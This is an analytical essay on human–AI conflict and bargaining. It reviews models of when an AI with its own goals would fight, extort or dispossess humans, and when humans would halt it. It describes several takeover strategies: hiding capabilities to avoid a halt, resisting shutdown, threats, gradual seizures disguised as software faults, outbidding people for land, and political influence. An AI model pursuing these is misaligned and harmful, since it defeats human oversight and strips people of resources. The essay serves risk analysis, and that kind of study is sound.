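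People might not attack in time even if these calculations favored it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would go to war to stop a rival's AI program, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying the program may not be feasible, and a war against a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. The paper notes that this complacency may make preventive war less likely but may also lead states to underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control. People might similarly fail to attack an AI that still looks like a useful product.

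Humans could also attack for bad reasons. Goldstein warns that leaders might blame AIs for lost jobs and start a war to distract voters, that people who fear losing their status may turn violent, and that an AI's speed might force humans into hurried decisions.

### Halting the AI instead of fighting it

Humans may have a less violent option than war while they still control AI development. In Mohseni's two-period model, they can stop the AI before it becomes more capable and independent, and both sides then keep what they had. Humans do this if they expect the next agreement to leave them worse off. They are more likely to stop the AI the more independence and bargaining power it would gain.

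The loss to both sides can be enormous. In his main numerical example, an AI that doesn't care about people at first leaves them about 62% of resources. Better technology would later let them live equally well on about 19%. The AI could leave them that much and still produce about a hundred times what it produced before. Both sides would therefore gain from continuing if the AI could commit to leaving people that 19%. If it can't, humans may reasonably halt it and give up all that growth.

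Humans can be more likely to halt an AI that cares somewhat about them, even when halting it leaves both sides worse off. Mohseni varied how independent the AI would become and how much bargaining power it would gain. Humans halted it at a loss to both sides in 65% of cases when it cared nothing for people, and in 86% when it gave human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1. The more caring AI treats humans so well at first that they have more to lose by letting it grow. Halts that hurt both sides disappeared only when the weight rose above about 0.995. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and the weights depend on how he measured each side's welfare.

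He recommends building ways to bind AIs to future terms while humans can still halt them, since terms that humans negotiate later will reflect the AIs' greater power. He also advises against using capability alone to decide whether to halt an AI, because that rewards AIs for hiding what they can do.

A promise may be enough to prevent war even if the other side doubts it will be kept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper finds that this would be very hard if the rivals were already confident they would be trampled, but that the prospects are better if they are unsure. In the two-period example with 10% damage, suppose the AI leaves humans everything in the first period and promises them 40% in the second, but will dictate its own terms if it breaks the promise. Humans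 would choose peace if they thought the AI was at least 61% likely to keep its word.

A halt could still lead to war if the AI resisted it. An AI that expects humans to halt it, like one that fears shutdown, may decide to act while it can.

### Keeping a war limited

Enemies often hold back even while fighting. They may spare cities, stay on their own side of a river or leave nuclear weapons unused, because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do so too.

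The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies reach this kind of confidence through focal points, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These work best when they apply to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein thinks many of these focal points would be missing in a war with AIs. An AI might have no cities or territory, and no civilians whom humans could spare in exchange for the safety of their own. Its data centers may be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people. Distance protects countries on different continents from each other, but it may be little obstacle to software.

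His remedies are meant to create the missing symmetry. AIs could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war might stop at its border. Humans and AIs could also publish what the physicist Leo Szilard called a "price list", which would match each human city to a group of AI computers so that the penalty for destroying either was known in advance. For an AI that doesn't need human workers, this might be one of the few reasons to spare a city's people. He also suggests giving AIs a place in democratic institutions, since democracies have rarely fought one another.

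However, rules that make war less destructive also weaken the deterrent to starting one. In the two-period example, cutting the damage from 30% to 10% by agreeing to spare factories and data centers would lead to war where peace had been possible. Limits that protect people but not the AI's equipment avoid this problem, but the AI has less reason to agree to them.

### Which failures could smarter agents avoid?

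In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine whether AIs clever enough to fight a terrible war would also be clever enough to avoid one. They argue that, leaving aside a few implausible cases, rational agents end up in a conflict they would all have preferred to avoid for one of three reasons: they have private information that they won't or can't reveal, they can't commit to a peaceful deal, or they fail to coordinate.

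More capable AIs might overcome the information and commitment problems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes AIs that let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what the deal requires, so that neither side exposes its weaknesses. The AIs could also build a successor designed to carry out a treaty. An AI that could bind itself this way could make the promise that would have prevented the war in the two-period example.

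Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fail to avoid war. An AI that stopped to make itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals. AIs might learn to start destructive wars before they learn to build trustworthy successors. And some agents may be too complex for anyone to predict how willing they are to fight without running simulations that need a lot of computing power. Humans also can't make copies of themselves for inspection, and they may not understand the copy that an AI shows them. AIs could therefore solve these problems among themselves long before they could solve them with people.

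A better ability to make binding commitments doesn't prevent coordination failures, and it can make them worse. Suppose an AI binds itself to accept no less than 60% of what is in dispute, and humans, before they hear of this, bind themselves to accept no less than 50%. Neither side can back down, so they fight, although both would have preferred many possible divisions to fighting. Agents could reduce this danger by committing in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands are incompatible. But Clifton also warns that a partial improvement in credibility might encourage agents to make more threats and carry them out.

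Some AIs might care less about avoiding war. A spiteful AI would count human losses as a gain, and one that enjoyed risk would accept worse odds. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if it rewards an AI for beating its opponents rather than for doing well, since harming an opponent would then raise its score.

A war could be much worse for humans than for an AI even if the AI isn't spiteful. Clifton and colleagues point out that a conflict that is costly to people is probably, but not necessarily, costly to the AIs too. If a war would kill a billion people and destroy only 1% of what the AI wants, the deaths give humans a reason to concede more but give the AI no reason to demand less. And if the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, no peaceful division is better for it than war. Better information and binding promises wouldn't prevent that war, because the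 AI would not be making a mistake.

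## Could an AI get what it wants without paying these costs?

An AI that would lose too much by fighting could threaten to fight instead. It could also take property in pieces too small for people to fight over, buy the land and energy that people depend on, or get governments to change the rules. The costs of conflict deter an AI from using these methods only if they lead to conflict or bring some of the same losses.

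None of the four requires killing anyone, so the AI could keep most of the value of humans as a hedge. But people who had lost their farmland and tools would be less able to help it after a disaster.

| Method | Costs it mostly avoids | Costs it can still bring |
|---|---|---|
| Demands backed by threats | Destruction and the risk of defeat, if people give in | Resistance by rivals, damaged standing, and all the costs of war if people refuse |
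| Small seizures | Destruction, defeat and resistance, while each seizure stays small | Damaged standing and resistance once others see a pattern |
| Outbidding people | Destruction, defeat, resistance and damaged standing | Loss of the hedge, if people can no longer afford to live |
| Political influence | Destruction, defeat and most damage to its standing | Resistance from voters and from rivals that the new rules would hurt |

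### Demands backed by threats

Suppose humans own 10% of everything, and an AI that is sure to win would lose 2% of everything in a war for it. Fighting would gain the AI a net 8%, so it can demand 8% and leave humans 2%. If humans could still do as much damage afterwards, a second war would gain the AI nothing, and they could safely keep their 2%. But they may have given up the land and power stations that allowed them to do damage. If the harm they can threaten is always a fifth of what they own, the next demand leaves them 0.4%, and the one after that 0.08%.

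Steven Byrnes, who called such settlements extortion in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, points out that the same AI or another one could repeat the threat five minutes later and ask for far more. People who expect this have a reason to refuse the first demand.

Weak states often refuse strong states' demands. Threats meant to make an opponent change something have worked only 35% of the time, according to *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025). In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that strong states' threats fail partly because their targets care about reputation, since a state that gives in once may face more demands. A strong state can compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but *Goliath's Curse* argues that military strength adds to the information problems that make this difficult.

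Whether coercion works also depends on what the stronger side demands. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun (2015) studied 30 crises between the United States and weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and failed half the time, most often because its demands threatened the other state's survival. An AI that wanted human property would therefore do better to leave people enough to live on, but the risk of refusal would give it less reason to leave them the rest of their property.

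### How bad could a peaceful deal be?

Mohseni shows that even a deal both sides prefer to war can leave humans worse off than they were before AI, because the AI has no reason to offer more than a war would cost it.

A small share of the universe could still be enormous. *Agenda* describes an AI that could almost certainly take over but would rather avoid the risk, so it asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans the rest. By Toby Ord's estimates, that 0.1% would be about 15 million galaxies. *Agenda* still treats needing such a deal as a catastrophic failure to give the AI the right goals.

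A deal over Earth alone could be much harsher. If everyone lived as close together as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometer, homes and towns would take up about 4% of the world's land. Farming now uses about a third of it. Suppose people need 5% of all resources to live as they did before AI, and the AI would lose only 0.5% by killing everyone, perhaps because it could use a disease that doesn't harm machines. The AI would then offer at most 0.5%. That would let a tenth of the population live as before, or give everyone a tenth of what they need.

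Better technology could eventually reduce people's needs. But an AI in a hurry to expand would want land and energy most at the beginning, before that technology had spread.

An AI with different goals may prefer negotiating to fighting, but anyone who concludes from this that it is safe to build also has to show that its terms would be better than what people have now.

### Seizures too small to fight over

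Thomas Schelling compared gradual encroachment to a child testing his parents' order to stay out of the water. In the passage that Good Authority's *Salami Tactics in the East China Sea* quotes, the child stands in the shallows, then wades, then goes a little deeper. No single step seems worth punishing, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) models two rival states and finds that this approach is most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, the seizure takes little effort and is hard for the victim to reverse, the victim doesn't expect more seizures, and the first gain makes further gains possible.

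An AI might meet all five conditions. If its software already ran a power station, it could take control without moving any robots, and the owners might have to cut off a city's electricity to get the station back. It could also blame a software fault and apologize. States have long used similar excuses, such as claiming that a patrol crossed a border by mistake.

Suppose humans would lose 0.5% of everything by resisting, and the AI takes 0.4% at a time. No single seizure is worth resisting, but 25 of them would take the whole 10% that humans own. But if people thought there was a 50% chance of ten more seizures, they would expect to lose 2.4% by doing nothing, and resisting would be worthwhile if it could stop the AI. The AI would therefore want to space the seizures out and give each one a different explanation.

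*Salami Tactics* cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain land by seizing it and daring the other side to respond as to gain it by threats. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Small seizures have become the main form of conquest, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), but miscalculated ones have also started many of the wars since 1945.

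A state can also go too far after early successes. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with hardly any fighting, but its attempt to take Kyiv in 2022 started a long and very costly war. An AI that kept its seizures small would avoid most of the destruction and danger of a war, but it would have to judge correctly what people would tolerate. As Guive argues, each seizure would also weaken the property rights that other AIs rely on, at least once those AIs recognized it as theft.

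### Outbidding people for land and energy

An AI that pays for everything it takes doesn't damage its standing or frighten other owners. Mohseni points out that such an AI can still leave humans with less, because it may outbid them for land, energy and materials.

How this affects people depends on what they own. Suppose a retired couple has a fixed income of $30,000 a year and spends $10,000 of it on rent, food and heating. If AIs bid these prices up fivefold, the same things cost $50,000, which the couple can't afford. If they also own land that used to bring in $5,000 a year, it now brings in $25,000, and their total income of $55,000 is enough. So people with plenty of land gain when AIs want it, but people who live on wages or fixed savings may lose everything they need. Landowners who sell might become very rich but never be able to afford to buy the land back.

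People can starve this way without anyone stealing from them. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine, but that wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what farm laborers could pay. Other scholars think he underestimated how badly the harvest had failed.

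Jobs wouldn't necessarily keep people alive, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their pay would cover food. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* suggests supporting people through taxes, for example with a basic income, or giving them a direct share of AI profits. Either would work only while governments kept it in place.

### Changing the rules

AIs might therefore want to influence governments. In his exchange with Barnett, Byrnes compares AIs to companies that lobby to pay less tax, pollute more and write the regulations they have to follow. He thinks AIs could do more harm this way because, unlike the people who run companies, they don't need breathable air, so they might support laws that slowly made the Earth unlivable.

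A law can take nearly everything from a class of owners without a war. After the Second World War, the American occupation of Japan pushed through a land reform that forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland to the government, which resold it to the tenants. The landlords were paid a fixed price, and inflation soon made that money almost worthless. This reform helped millions of poor farmers, but AIs could use the same method against human owners. The AIs would need enough political support, and voters might reverse the law while they still had the power.

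Barnett doesn't think every loss of influence is harmful. When immigrants arrive, existing residents have a smaller share of the country's political power, but trade can make both groups better off. He contrasts this with an invasion, in which the population loses its freedom by force. A commenter who works on controlling AIs told Barnett he would still be scared if he knew AIs would never break the law, but most of his fears would go away if he also knew they would never lie. That seems right about politics, since voters who know what they are giving up can at least refuse, but honest AIs could still outbid them for land.

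### Why an AI might leave people alone

Barnett's argument against an AI attacking people is strongest when human labor is worthless. People would then be easy to defeat, but also too weak to get in the AI's way. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with others. Others might have a reason to fight hunter-gatherers if they controlled the world's major governments, but they don't, so nobody would gain from fighting them. An AI that could grow rich by trading with other AIs would have little reason to risk a war over the small amount that people needed.

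Barnett expects people to do better than wild animals, which humans often harm simply by clearing land. People can make agreements and take part in a legal system, and they might use technology to enhance their abilities or become uploads.

A related argument draws on how humans treat other species. People protect bees because crops need pollination, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than wiping them out, and pay almost no attention to plankton. A more capable AI could kill people more easily, but it could also cooperate with them or avoid them more easily, so we can't infer from its greater ability which it would choose. On this view, extermination is only one of many possible outcomes, and probably an unusual one.

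Robbing people may also be a waste of effort. In one of Thompson's models, humans produce only what they need to live on, and an impatient AI does best by ignoring them because it has better uses for the energy that robbing them would take. However, people in this model are safe because they stay poor, and the model assumes that the AI has no use for the land they live on.

The same assumption weakens the comparison with other species. Plankton are mostly safe from human indifference because few people want to build in the open ocean. Land animals have done much worse. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the total mass of mammals on Earth, with humans and their livestock making up the rest. Hunter-gatherers are no threat today partly because farmers and herders have taken most of their land. Bees are useful to humans because they pollinate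 crops, so they are a poor model for people who have no work to offer.

### Are people who only consume easy to rob?

Critics of Barnett reply that people who own property but produce little have often lost it, especially when someone else wanted it. During China's land reform in the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Communists took the landlords' fields and had many of the landlords killed, probably at least several hundred thousand, though estimates vary widely. The economy didn't depend on the landlords' survival, because the new owners could farm the land without them.

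Retired people are Barnett's best counterexample. They consume much more than they produce, yet in rich countries their property is among the safest. But they can vote, they have children who care about them, and almost everyone expects to be old one day. Only the last has a clear equivalent among AIs, which may expect to become obsolete. Landlords and retired people both live on what others produce, so that alone can't explain why one group was robbed and the other wasn't. Whether those with power have another reason to protect a group seems to matter more.

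Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, humans lose nothing when it stops needing them. But an AI with an insatiable goal would also want what humans have, so it would be less likely to leave them alone.

### A negligible share or a tempting one?

Much of this disagreement is about how much human property would add to what the AI could already use, which depends on whether the AI is still growing.

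Suppose an AI with an insatiable goal shares Earth with humans, who own 5% of it, and neither can expand beyond Earth. The AI would permanently gain about 5% of everything by taking the humans' share, so it would do this even if there were a 1% chance of losing everything.

Suppose the AI will soon expand into space and its capital doubles every year. Taking the human 5% only gives it a head start. Taking a share *x* puts the AI ahead by log₂(1 / (1 − *x*)) years, by the same formula that gave the delay from a war.

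| Human share | Head start from taking it | Greatest gain if δ = 0.99 | Greatest gain if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 27 days | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | About 1 hour | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

For a patient AI, the 5% is now worth only 0.07% of what it hopes to achieve, so even a 0.1% chance of total defeat would deter an attack. This supports Barnett even if the AI's goal is insatiable, because the AI could want the human share and still find it too small to justify the risk of fighting.

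But the same AI would take the 0.07% if it could do so safely, and it might see no danger in buying up farmland or lobbying for a new tax. The share's tiny size therefore protects people much better from a risky war than from being outbid or outvoted.

An AI would probably be most tempted to take human property after it stops needing human workers but before it can get much from space. People would then still own a large part of the land, energy and ore within its reach, and any holdup in getting these would delay everything it planned to do later.
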